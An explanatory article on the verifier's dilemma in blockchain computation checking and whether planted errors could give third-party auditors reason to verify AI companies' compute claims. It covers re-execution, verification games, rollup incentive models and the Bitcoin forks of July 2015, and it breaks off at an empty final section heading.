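# The verifier's dilemma and planted errors: could they make it worthwhile for third parties to check AI compute claims?

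## What is an AI compute claim, and how could an outsider check one?

An AI compute claim is a statement about what a set of AI chips did, such as how a company trained a model, how much computation the training took, or which model answered a customer's question. Checking such a claim costs money, sometimes as much as doing the work again, and a checker whose only income is a reward for catching errors earns nothing when there are none. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. One solution they have proposed is for whoever runs the scheme to plant errors on purpose, so that careful checkers have something to find. They designed it for anonymous strangers who check one another's computations for pay. It is an open question whether planted errors would also give independent auditors a reason to check AI companies' claims carefully.

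On 4 December 2026 two co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published facts about its training that AI developers usually keep secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released a curve of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications), and that outsiders had generally guessed too high.

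California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, sets its threshold for that number at 10²⁶ operations, so a developer slightly above the threshold has a reason to report a figure slightly below it. McCandlish does not appear to be underreporting for this reason, since Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to cover more Claude models. Still, outsiders have only the company's word for the figure, and its meaning is not obvious. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the word "most" means the largest models may have used more.

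A customer who pays to use a large model over the internet has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The text they get back doesn't prove that the large model wrote it, and the provider could save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model.

### Kinds of claim, and who wants proof

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the job of verification down into separate claims. Several concern work that a developer has declared:

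- It trained a model in the way it describes, with the data and code it names.
- Certain outputs came from a certain model, run on certain inputs. (Running a finished model to get answers is inference.)
- Chips that it describes as busy with something other than AI really were.
- The model or the data, honestly described, also meets some rule, for instance that the training data held no prohibited biological sequences.

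Other claims concern what the developer may have left out. A verifier may want to know that no large undeclared job ran in the reported data centres, and that the developer has no unreported ones. Repeating a declared training run can show that the declaration is accurate, but it can't reveal a second run in another building. Baker and colleagues therefore combine repetition with bookkeeping, in which sensors such as power meters estimate a data centre's total work and the declared jobs have to add up to that total. They also warn that a sensible cheat will attack the weakest of these checks.

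Customers mostly care about inference. Regulators care about training totals and about whether a company tested the model it actually sells. States that sign an agreement to limit AI need the whole list, because each has a reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would let operators turn the data centres back on.

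Another kind of claim, about how a company divides its chips among different uses, gained attention in November 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. The aim is to allow a slowdown in AI development that others can confirm. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketched the database behind such a report, with a line for each job giving the type of work, the user, the type and hours of chips, the model and the data. One invented entry records 96,000 chip-hours of research and development. Dean and Larsen think that simple logging would fail against a company with a strong motive to cheat, but that extra auditing measures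 could hold the error to about 6%. Anthropic has published figures of this kind about itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to have embedded evaluators from several outside organisations monitor the numbers, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed technical ways to produce evidence for compute claims at a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists the subjects: confidential computing (hardware that shields a job and can provide evidence of what ran), zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, analog sensors and formal verification. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation was correct, and it reveals nothing else. If developers could produce one for a whole training run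 with little extra computation, the verifier's dilemma would largely go away, since checking would take almost no effort.

Sensors are also cheap to run, but they check less. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that one AI chip drew and fitted a model to the periods of permitted work (idling and inference). The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, if the operator secretly trains while the verifier records the "permitted" baseline, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of trouble. Current readings that distinguish training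 from inference also don't show which data went in or whether the declared result is right, so somebody has to repeat the work to check those.

### Re-execution, commitments and random samples

Re-execution means running all or part of a computation again and comparing the results. Repeating the whole computation is impractical for a frontier model. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ of them. Even 30,000 such chips would need about three months, and no auditor has that many to spare.

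A verifier can get most of the benefit from a small part of the work, provided the developer first fixes its records so that it cannot change them later. The developer can do this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash (256 bits in common versions). Finding two different files with the same hash is practically impossible, so a developer that publishes a file's hash commits itself to that file without showing it to anyone. When the developer later hands over the file, the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one.

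Designers use a Merkle tree to avoid publishing a separate hash for each of a million records. The developer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the developer to every record in the tree. To prove later that a record belongs to the tree, the developer shows the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. With a million records the path has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

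Suppose a developer saves a copy of its model, a checkpoint, at 1,000 points in the training run, and commits to these checkpoints and the data used between them. The verifier then picks segments between checkpoints at random. For each one, it loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training on the committed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The developer must commit first, because if it knew which segments would be checked, it could do honest work on those and invent the rest. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier repeats *k* of them, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. Repeating 30 of 1,000 segments catches a developer that faked a tenth of them about 96% of the time, but one that faked a single segment only 3% of the time. Sampling can therefore miss a lie that matters if it is confined to a few segments.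 Baker and colleagues likewise caution that methods based on sampling may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise.

Re-running three per cent of the run above would still keep 900 chips busy for three months. The verifier also needs the developer's weights, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose doing the work on a small cluster that both sides have secured and that lets out little more than a verdict. They say that detecting code and data a developer has crafted to pass a partial re-execution is an unsolved problem. Comparing the results is also difficult, because two honest runs of the same AI computation can differ slightly in their numbers.

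### The verification game

If the verifier's result differs from the developer's, at least one of them is wrong, and a third party may have to decide which. Computer scientists have a method that lets a referee with very little computing power settle a dispute about a very long computation. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) uses this method in TrueBit, a system for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and it can run small programs. Every one of those computers runs every program, which makes the network trustworthy but limits it to tiny amounts of work. In TrueBit, the network is the referee, the solver is the party that performs the computation and reports the result, and a verifier is anyone who checks that result.

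The game begins when a verifier has run the whole computation privately and reached a different answer. Solver and verifier now each hold a history of the machine's complete internal state after every step. They proceed as follows:

1. The solver picks *c* moments, equally far apart across the stretch in dispute, and publishes a Merkle root of the machine's state at each.
2. The verifier compares these with its own history and names the first one that differs.
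3. The referee checks only the form of the moves, namely that the solver posted *c* roots and that the verifier named one of them.
4. The stretch between the last state on which they agree and the first on which they differ becomes the new stretch in dispute, and they start again.

A player who misses a deadline loses at once. Take a computation of a million steps, with ten checkpoints a round, in which the solver's history goes wrong at step 345,678:

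| Round | Stretch in dispute | Steps between checkpoints | First checkpoint that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 to 400,000 | 10,000 | 350,000 |
| 3 | 340,000 to 350,000 | 1,000 | 346,000 |
| 4 | 345,000 to 346,000 | 100 | 345,700 |
| 5 | 345,600 to 345,700 | 10 | 345,680 |
| 6 | 345,670 to 345,680 | 1 | 345,678 |

After six rounds, the players agree about the state after step 345,677 but disagree about the state one step later. The referee runs that single step to see who is right. Each round divides the disputed stretch by *c*, so a computation of *t* steps takes about log *t* / log *c* rounds, which here is 6 / 1. The same dispute would take 20 rounds with two checkpoints a round and three rounds with a hundred, though using a hundred would require 300 published hashes instead of 60.

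A dishonest solver cannot avoid being caught by lying about the intermediate states. At the start of every round, the players agree about the beginning of the stretch and disagree about its end, so they must first differ somewhere within it. False intermediate states move that point earlier and true ones move it later, but the solver must eventually defend a step from a state both sides accept to one that does not follow from it. A verifier who raises a false alarm ends up attacking a correct step and pays for the resources the game used.

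The referee needs to see only the parts of the machine's state that the disputed step reads or changes. The solver reveals these parts from the last two Merkle trees and uses Merkle paths to prove that they belong to the roots. Teutsch and Reitwießner give a formula for the amount of data that the players write to the blockchain. With 256-bit hashes and a machine state of a billion bits, the dispute in the table takes about six kilobytes.

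Some computations allow a shorter game. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) describes one for multiplying two matrices, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. Say one entry of the product should be 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 and the solver reports 20. The verifier points to that entry and writes out the running total as 0, 5, 19. The solver then has to find a wrong addition in the verifier's working, and loses after two rounds because there is none. The example relies on exact arithmetic, just as the longer game relies on both players getting identical states from identical steps.

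All of this leaves the referee with little work, but the verifier must still run the entire computation before it can know whether there is anything to dispute.

### An honest party, and where to find one

Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the idea of the game to three cryptographers who developed it earlier for ordinary cloud computing. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, call the setting refereed delegation. A client with a weak computer gives the same task to two or more servers. The client accepts the answer if the servers agree, and otherwise referees a game between them. The client is guaranteed the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), by the same group, presents Quin, a prototype for Windows programs. They tested it on live cloud servers and found it efficient for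 both the servers and the client.

A client who hires two competing cloud companies and pays both can probably assume that at least one server is honest. Jain and colleagues kept a version of this assumption for their network of strangers, where at least one participant, or a fixed share of them, had to be able and willing to check. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it too strong for a public blockchain. They wrote that somebody who loyally spends computing power on checking, with no reward, "most likely does not exist" there. They doubted people's willingness to do unpaid work more than their honesty.

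That doubt goes back to *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* by Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015), which named the verifier's dilemma. They studied Ethereum when it still relied on miners, computers that race to solve a puzzle for the right to add the next block of transactions to the ledger and collect a reward. The rules also require every miner to check the transactions in everyone else's blocks, but miners aren't paid for this. Checking simple payments takes almost no time, so miners may as well do it. When transactions contain substantial computations, however, a miner who checks them falls behind in the race. Luu and colleagues showed that this makes practical attacks possible. An attacker can waste the effort of miners who check by publishing transactions that take a long time to verify, or can get miners who skip the checks to accept wrong results.

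Skipping is also risky, because a miner who builds on an invalid block loses the reward if the rest of the network notices and discards the block. Jain and colleagues explain that one miner's best choice therefore depends on what the others are doing. As Teutsch and Reitwießner put it, "A rational miner doesn't know what to do!" Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) calculate the gain from skipping in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*. In their example, ten miners have equal computing power, a new block appears every 12 seconds, checking one takes 3.18 seconds, and all blocks are valid. If nine miners check and one does not, the one who skips earns about 22% more than its fair share. They found the effect was small on Ethereum as it stood in 2020, but expected it to grow with block size.

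A basic premise of Bitcoin's design is that honest participants control most of the computing power. The 2015 paper's authors instead assumed that participants are rational, as NUS School of Computing's *Professor Prateek Saxena Honoured with ACM CCS Test-of-Time Award* (2025) recounts. According to Truebit, the company that Teutsch founded, one reviewer at first recommended a strong rejection, but a split in the Bitcoin ledger in July 2015 persuaded the reviewers that the problem was real.

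The verification game relieves miners of checking, but the dilemma returns for the verifier. If the game works perfectly, a solver who believes that somebody is checking expects to lose any dispute over a wrong answer, and so submits correct ones. The verifier then repeats each computation, paying for the chips and electricity, and never finds anything to challenge. If verifiers are rewarded only for successful challenges, they have good reason to stop. A solver can then submit a wrong answer safely, because the game starts only when somebody has repeated the computation and objects.

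## Why do rewards for catching errors fail when errors are rare?

If cheating becomes safe, it becomes more common, which gives verifiers errors to catch again. The verifier's dilemma can therefore settle at a point where solvers cheat occasionally and verifiers check some of the time. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) calculated where that point lies in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*. They work at Offchain Labs, which develops an optimistic rollup, a system that runs computations away from a main blockchain and accepts the results unless someone disputes them within a set period, usually seven days.

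### One solver and one verifier

In the simplest version of their game, a solver posts a claim that is either true or false. The verifier decides whether to check it without knowing which it is. Four amounts matter:

- *C* is the cost of checking one claim.
- *R* is the deposit that the solver loses if the verifier catches a false claim. The verifier receives it as a reward.
- *L* is what the verifier loses if a false claim goes through, for instance its own deposit.
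- *U* is what the solver gains if a false claim goes through, which could be all the money held in the rollup.

| | The claim is false | The claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | Verifier gets *R* − *C*, solver gets −*R* | Verifier gets −*C*, solver gets 0 |
| Verifier does not check | Verifier gets −*L*, solver gets *U* | Both get 0 |

In every cell, either the solver or the verifier would do better by switching. If the solver is honest and the verifier checks, the verifier can save *C* by stopping. Once it stops, the solver can gain *U* by cheating. If the solver cheats, the verifier does better to check, provided that *C* is less than *R* + *L*. And if the verifier checks, the solver does better to be honest, which returns them to the first case.

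In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. This game therefore has no equilibrium in which each side always makes the same choice. Its only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

Let π be the probability that a claim is false. A verifier who checks earns π*R* − *C* on average, and one who doesn't check earns −π*L*. The two are equal when

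π = *C* / (*R* + *L*).

Let α be the probability that the verifier checks. A false claim earns the solver (1 − α)*U* − α*R* on average, while a true one earns nothing. These are equal when

α = *U* / (*R* + *U*).

The formula for π shows why rewards for catching errors can't eliminate them. The verifier pays *C* for every claim it checks but collects *R* only when a claim is false. When the share of false claims falls below *C* / (*R* + *L*), checking costs more than it is worth and the verifier stops, so the share can reach zero only if checking is free.

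Mamageishvili and Felten give an example with amounts they consider realistic. A check costs $1, the solver's deposit is $1 million, the verifier's is $100,000, and the rollup holds $1 billion. The solver then posts a false claim about once in 1.1 million claims, and the verifier checks 99.9% of the time. A false claim gets through only if the verifier doesn't check it, so this happens about once in 1.1 billion claims. With $1 billion at stake, the expected loss is 91 cents per claim.

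This result is reassuring only because a check costs so little compared with the deposits. If a check cost $100,000 and the other amounts stayed the same, 9% of claims would be false and the expected loss would be about $91,000 per claim. Re-executing a substantial part of an AI training run is much closer to the second case than to the first.

### Why a larger penalty leads to fewer checks

An obvious remedy is to raise *R*, which is both the solver's penalty and the verifier's reward. But α = *U* / (*R* + *U*) falls as *R* rises, so the verifier checks less often. Mamageishvili and Felten explain that a larger reward would encourage checking if nothing else changed. However, it also makes the solver cheat less, and this leaves the verifier with less to find. The formulas give the following results for their example as the solver's deposit grows:

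| Solver's deposit *R* | False claims per billion | Share of claims checked | False claims that get through, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5,000 | 99.99% | 0.50 |
| $1 million | 909 | 99.9% | 0.91 |
| $10 million | 99 | 99.0% | 0.98 |
| $100 million | 10 | 90.9% | 0.91 |
| $1 billion | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |

A deposit 10,000 times larger makes false claims 5,000 times rarer, but just as many get through. The most get through when the deposit *R* is √(*UL*), here $10 million. Larger deposits still help because they lead to fewer disputes, which delay the rollup even when the verifier catches the false claim. A solver with no deposit always cheats because it has nothing to lose. If *C* is less than *L*, the verifier then always checks, so no false claims get through, but every claim ends in a dispute.

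Game theorists knew this pattern long before blockchains. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the theory to studies of arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. The best-known version concerns speeding drivers. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) proved that in equilibrium a higher fine leaves the frequency of speeding unchanged and only makes enforcement less frequent. Economists had argued that a higher fine should reduce speeding, because drivers weigh the fine against the chance of meeting the police. Tsebelis objected that this chance depends on what drivers do: if they slow down, the police have less reason to patrol, and drivers speed up again.

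In the rollup game, by contrast, a larger *R* does reduce cheating, because the verifier receives it, whereas the police don't receive the fine. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) separates the criminal's penalty from the inspector's reward. A citizen gains *g* from a crime and pays a penalty *p* if caught, while an inspector pays *k* to inspect and earns *r* for catching a criminal. In equilibrium, the crime rate is *k*/*r* and the inspection rate is *g*/*p*, so the penalty affects only the inspection rate and the reward affects only the crime rate. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect".

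If a rollup raised the solver's deposit but destroyed the extra money instead of paying it to the verifier, verifiers would therefore check less often and solvers would make no fewer false claims. Rollups destroy part of a forfeited deposit because otherwise a solver who secretly also ran a verifier could catch its own false claim and get all its money back.

The Ethereum research forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* sums up the problem as "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." This slightly overstates the problem, because in equilibrium some verifiers keep checking, and just enough errors remain to pay for their work.

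Real people may not behave as the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009) ran two laboratory experiments and concluded that penalties do deter crime because people think strategically only up to a point (*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*). Ishikawa and Fontanari reached a similar result without assuming any strategic thinking. They simulated finite populations in which citizens and inspectors copy others who are doing better, and found that high penalties often eliminated crime.

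That effect disappeared when there were very few inspectors per citizen. The outcome then depended on the initial crime rate. If it was above *k*/*r*, inspecting was profitable and crime died out. If it was below *k*/*r*, inspecting lost money, the inspectors stopped, and eventually every citizen was a criminal. These outcomes are exaggerated because agents in the model can only copy one another, so a strategy that everyone has dropped never comes back. But the model reproduces the order of events in the verifier's dilemma, in which an initially honest system first loses its checkers and then becomes dishonest.

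### Twelve verifiers instead of one

A rollup could also try to protect itself by recruiting more verifiers. Mamageishvili and Felten extend their game to *n* verifiers, who simultaneously decide whether to check. Those who find a false claim share *R* equally. A verifier who stays silent about a false claim loses its whole deposit if nobody catches the claim, and a smaller amount if somebody else does.

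The solver cares only whether at least one of them checks. It is indifferent between cheating and honesty when that probability is *U* / (*R* + *U*), the same value as before, however many verifiers there are. Each verifier therefore checks with probability

α = 1 − (*R* / (*R* + *U*))^(1/*n*).

With twelve verifiers and the amounts from the earlier example, each verifier checks only 44% of the time and otherwise relies on the rest. Together they perform about 5.3 checks per claim, compared with one when there was a single verifier. The chance that at least one of them checks is still 99.9%.

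False claims also become more common. A verifier who finds one now shares the reward and can expect about $190,000 instead of $1 million, so checking is worthwhile only if there are more errors to find. The formulas give 3.4 to 5.3 false claims per million, compared with 0.9 for a single verifier. The exact figure depends on how much a silent verifier loses when someone else catches the error.

Multiplying the rate of false claims by the 0.1% chance that nobody checks gives a failure probability between about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ and 5.2 × 10⁻⁹. The paper prints about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times the lower figure and doesn't follow from its equations. The printed number is the rate of false claims multiplied by the chance that somebody does check. Even with the correction, twelve verifiers are about four to six times worse than one.

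Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that a rollup should have as few verifiers as possible, but not necessarily just one, because a sole verifier could go offline and leave the rollup unprotected. If two of the twelve go offline and the others check as often as before, the chance that nobody checks rises only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

They also consider outsiders who have put down no deposit but may still dispute a claim. Suppose one such outsider watches a rollup that already has one regular verifier. The outsider earns something only if the claim is false and the regular verifier has not checked it. Even if the outsider collected both deposits, its average reward would be a tenth of a cent for a check that costs a dollar. In this case, giving the outsider the right to check adds no security, because the outsider would never use that right.

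### Why pass-or-fail reports can't keep both sides honest

A cleverer system of rewards and fines might seem able to do better. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, proved that none can, as long as verifiers report only whether a computation passed or failed. They were designing a blockchain on which solvers train machine-learning models and verifiers repeat randomly chosen stages of the training. Their theorem has three conditions:

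- Each verifier reports either "Success" or "Fail" and nothing else.
- An honest check of honest work always gives "Success".
- An honest check costs something.

Under these conditions, no payment scheme has a pure-strategy equilibrium (one without random choices) in which the solver and the verifiers are all honest.

To prove this, suppose such an equilibrium exists, and consider one verifier while everyone else behaves honestly. If the verifier checks the work, it will report "Success", because the work was done honestly. If it reports "Success" without checking, it receives the same payment and saves the cost of the check. The verifier therefore does better by not checking, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

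The theorem holds even when payments depend on what all the verifiers reported and on what the solver really did. Payments can't depend on whether a verifier did the work, since nobody else observes that. A huge fine for approving false work makes no difference, because the lazy verifier has approved correct work. Repeating the whole computation later would reveal nothing wrong with the report.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how rare cheating must be before verifiers stop checking in their own basic design. If a training run costs *M* and has *T* stages, checking one stage costs *M*/*T*. Let *v*₊ be the most a verifier can earn for catching a cheat, and *v*₀ its expected pay when the work passes. A verifier does best to approve everything unseen if the share of dishonest solvers is below

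*M* / (*T*(*v*₊ − *v*₀)).

Verifiers stop checking when the share of solvers who cheat falls below the cost of a check divided by what the verifier gains from a catch. For example, if a run costs $1 million and has 1,000 stages, checking one stage costs $1,000. If catching a cheat pays $100,000 more than passing the work, verifiers stop checking once fewer than 1% of solvers cheat. This assumes that a single check always exposes a cheat. If dishonest solvers fake only a tenth of their stages, one check finds a fake a tenth of the time, and verifiers stop once fewer than 10% of solvers cheat.

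Verifiers may also check only some of the stages they are assigned. In a numerical test, Zhao and colleagues asked each of five verifiers to check 50 of 1,000 stages, and set the expected pay at twice the cost of checking them. Dishonest solvers faked a tenth of the stages. When every solver was honest, a verifier did best by checking nothing, even if the other four were diligent. When a substantial share of solvers cheated, checking 20 to 30 stages was enough to catch most of them. Checking 50 stages instead of 30 raises the chance of catching a dishonest solver only from 96% to 99.5%, so a verifier gains little from checking the last 20.

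Raising the reward can make up for rarer cheating only up to a point. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) point out in *It Takes Two* that no bounded reward covers the cost of checking as the share of cheats approaches zero. They add that a very low rate of cheating is hard to estimate. In the rollup example, verifiers would have to know whether solvers cheat once in a million claims or once in two million, because checking makes money at the first rate and loses money at the second.

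Designers still rely on rewards for successful challenges. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a challenger who estimates the probability that a result is wrong and can confirm the error at a known cost. The paper argues that correct results are a Nash equilibrium because every false claim is profitable to challenge. This works when the challenger has some reason to suspect a particular result before paying to check it. Otherwise, its estimate is simply the general error rate. That rate is zero in an honest equilibrium, so the challenger expects no reward for checking and the verifier's dilemma returns.

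The theorem does not rule out other kinds of scheme. Verifiers could report more than a pass or a fail, such as a harmless mark they can find only by doing the check. Or the scheme could ensure that some of the work is wrong.

### Checking at random, and cheating on purpose

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) considers several possible solutions, starting from a somewhat different game. The verifier can check a claim at a cost *x*, or challenge it without checking and lose its own deposit if the claim is true. If a challenge succeeds, the verifier receives half the solver's deposit and the rollup destroys the other half. If checking is free, the solver is honest in equilibrium and the verifier has nothing to challenge. Landis argues that even a small checking cost removes this equilibrium.

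Landis illustrates the point with deposits of *s* on both sides, a checking cost of *s*/24 and a gain of *z* = 24*s* from successful cheating. The mixed equilibrium Landis gives for this example is wrong. In it, solvers are honest 70% of the time, and verifiers check 80% of the time and sometimes challenge blindly. With so much cheating, checking earns about 0.11*s* on average and a blind challenge loses about 0.55*s*, so a rational verifier would always check. Landis required only that the verifier's average payoff be zero, but in a mixed equilibrium every option the verifier uses must have the same expected payoff.

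Under that condition, the solver cheats on one claim in 12, and the verifier checks 24 out of 25 and never challenges blindly. Landis's general conclusion therefore still holds, and one claim in 300 is false but goes undetected. That rate is far higher than in Mamageishvili and Felten's example because a check here costs a twelfth of the reward instead of a millionth.

One of Landis's remedies is to take the decision away from the verifier. A program on the main blockchain would check each claim with a fixed probability *p*, whether or not this was profitable. Cheating then earns the solver (1 − *p*)*z* − *ps* on average, which is negative if

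*p* > *z* / (*z* + *s*).

The right-hand side is the verifier's equilibrium rate, *U* / (*R* + *U*), in different notation. A verifier who checks for profit settles at this rate, which leaves the solver indifferent between cheating and computing honestly. A checker committed to a slightly higher rate makes cheating the worse choice, and it keeps checking even when it finds nothing. Avenhaus and colleagues call this commitment leadership, because the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that in a game with several inspections, the inspector can commit to the same random schedule it would use without commitment, and the other side will then act legally as long as inspections remain.

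Checking claims at random instead of checking all of them saves very little work when the gain from cheating is much larger than the penalty. With Landis's numbers, more than 96% of claims must be checked, and with Mamageishvili and Felten's, more than 99.9%. The rate falls to 10% only if the penalty is nine times the gain. Someone also has to pay for the checks, and any people who do them need a reason to do them properly.

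The other remedy is to plant errors. Mamageishvili and Felten observe that a verifier will always check if false claims arrive more often than *C* / (*R* + *L*). No self-interested solver would keep making false claims that often, since it would lose its deposit every time, but the system's designer could post them itself as planted faults. In their example, slightly more than one planted fault per 1.1 million claims is enough to make the verifier check everything. A real solver then never cheats, because it would certainly be caught. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because some of the claims are now false.

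The designer forfeits *R* for each planted fault, which at this minimum rate comes to 91 cents per claim. At that rate, a verifier does better by checking than by not checking, but it still loses 9 cents per claim, because it spends a dollar and wins back 91 cents on average. A verifier who is free to leave therefore needs a slightly higher rate of false claims, at least *C*/*R*, or one in a million, to break even. The designer then pays a dollar per claim, which equals the cost of the check. If twelve verifiers all check and share each reward, faults must be twelve times as frequent, and the designer pays $12 per claim.

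Planted faults therefore don't make checking cheaper. They improve on a flat fee because only a verifier who has done the check can find them, while one who approves everything without checking would still collect the fee.

Landis doubts this would work in practice. Somebody has to cover the forfeited deposits, and presumably only a few solvers, such as those run by the foundation behind a blockchain, would agree to make mistakes on purpose. Verifiers could then check only those solvers' work.

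## Does the dilemma show up in blockchains that people use?

The dilemma showed up in Bitcoin on 4 July 2015, when miners spent an hour and forty minutes extending a version of the ledger that broke Bitcoin's rules. The evidence from optimistic rollups is harder to interpret because it is mostly an absence of disputes.

### The Bitcoin forks of July 2015

Bitcoin's developers were introducing BIP66, which required a stricter format for digital signatures. Miners who supported the rule marked their blocks as version 3. Once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks carried that mark, upgraded software would reject blocks with an older version number. The network reached the threshold early on 4 July, and soon afterwards a small miner that had not upgraded produced one of these older blocks.

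If the other miners had checked this block, they would have discarded it. But roughly half of the network's computing power was mining without full checks, and some of those miners built on the invalid block. The invalid branch grew to six blocks before miners abandoned it. The next day, another invalid branch grew to three blocks, according to CoinDesk's *Double Spending Risk Remains After July 4th Bitcoin Fork* (2015).

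Miners skipped the checks to save time. A new block takes a while to travel across the network, and a miner often receives the block's header, a short summary, before the rest. Bitcoin developer Todd (2015) explained on the developers' mailing list that miners were running software modified to start on the next block without verifying the last one. This gained them a few seconds to a few tens of seconds per block, which mattered because their profit margins were low.

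Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so a miner who saves ten seconds per block by skipping the checks gains about 1.7% more useful working time. The two forks wasted nine blocks, which half the network normally finds in three hours. With the 1.7% gain, a miner would make up its share of that loss in about a week. Several large miners together lost more than $50,000 in income, but skipping the checks could still have been profitable if invalid blocks were rare.

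The forks also put other people at risk. Lightweight wallets, which rely on miners to check blocks, could show a payment as confirmed when it was only in the invalid branch. Merchants commonly waited for six blocks before treating a large payment as final, and the first fork was that long. No one is known to have used it to spend the same coins twice.

Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. CoinDesk's report focuses on the few miners who were late to install the update, while Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* attributes the forks to miners who built on blocks without properly validating them. BitMEX's *A complete history of Bitcoin's consensus forks* adds that some miners had signalled support for the new rule without upgrading. A late update explains why there was an invalid block, but the branch kept growing because other miners didn't validate the blocks they built on. Todd wrote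 that any invalid block, whatever its cause, would have had the same effect on the software miners were using at the time.

The forks are an example of the dilemma that Luu and colleagues described for miners. Many miners stopped checking because it saved them a few seconds. They had been skipping checks before 4 July without visible harm, until one invalid block, produced by accident, revealed it.

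### Who watches Arbitrum, OP Mainnet and Base?

Offchain Labs develops the rollup Arbitrum. Ed Felten, a co-founder of the company, said in September 2023 that nobody had submitted a fraud proof, a formal challenge to a false claim, since Arbitrum launched in August 2021. At that time, only about a dozen approved parties could act as validators, Arbitrum's name for those who post claims and dispute them.

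Having few verifiers is also best in Mamageishvili and Felten's model, but Arbitrum had a different reason for the limit. Arbitrum's *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* explains that its dispute system could not yet handle attackers willing to lose money to delay the rollup. An attacker with ten deposits could place one on a false claim and nine on the true one, then use the nine to challenge the false claim one after another, slowly losing each dispute on purpose. An honest validator would win in the end, but only after about ten dispute periods, or ten weeks if each lasts a week. Arbitrum planned to open the role to everyone once it had a protocol that limited the delay to one period, however many deposits the attacker gave up.

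OP Mainnet, the Optimism project's rollup, began letting users challenge invalid withdrawals in June 2024, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024). Before that, withdrawals depended on trusted third parties, so the absence of user challenges in those years is no evidence about whether users were checking. Base, which uses the same software, was to follow.

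By October 2026, the two largest optimistic rollups, Base and Arbitrum, had opened the validator role to anyone. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Offchain Labs, argues that opening the role doesn't give anyone a reason to take it. Validators typically aren't paid while every claim is correct, yet they need expertise and must be ready to make every move in a dispute.

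They also need a large deposit. On Arbitrum, a validator must lock up at least 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $11 million at January 2026 prices, to post a claim, including one that disputes someone else's. Someone who runs the software at home could notice a false claim, but would then have to find that much money or persuade someone who has it to act before the dispute period ends.

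Anchuri and colleagues conclude that the role is unsuitable for most parties, and call this the rollup form of the verifier's dilemma. They study payments for nodes that can prove they have run the transactions, whether or not they also act as validators. Offchain Labs would have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, though researchers proposing a remedy have some reason to emphasize the problem.

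### Is the dilemma overstated, or has nobody tested it?

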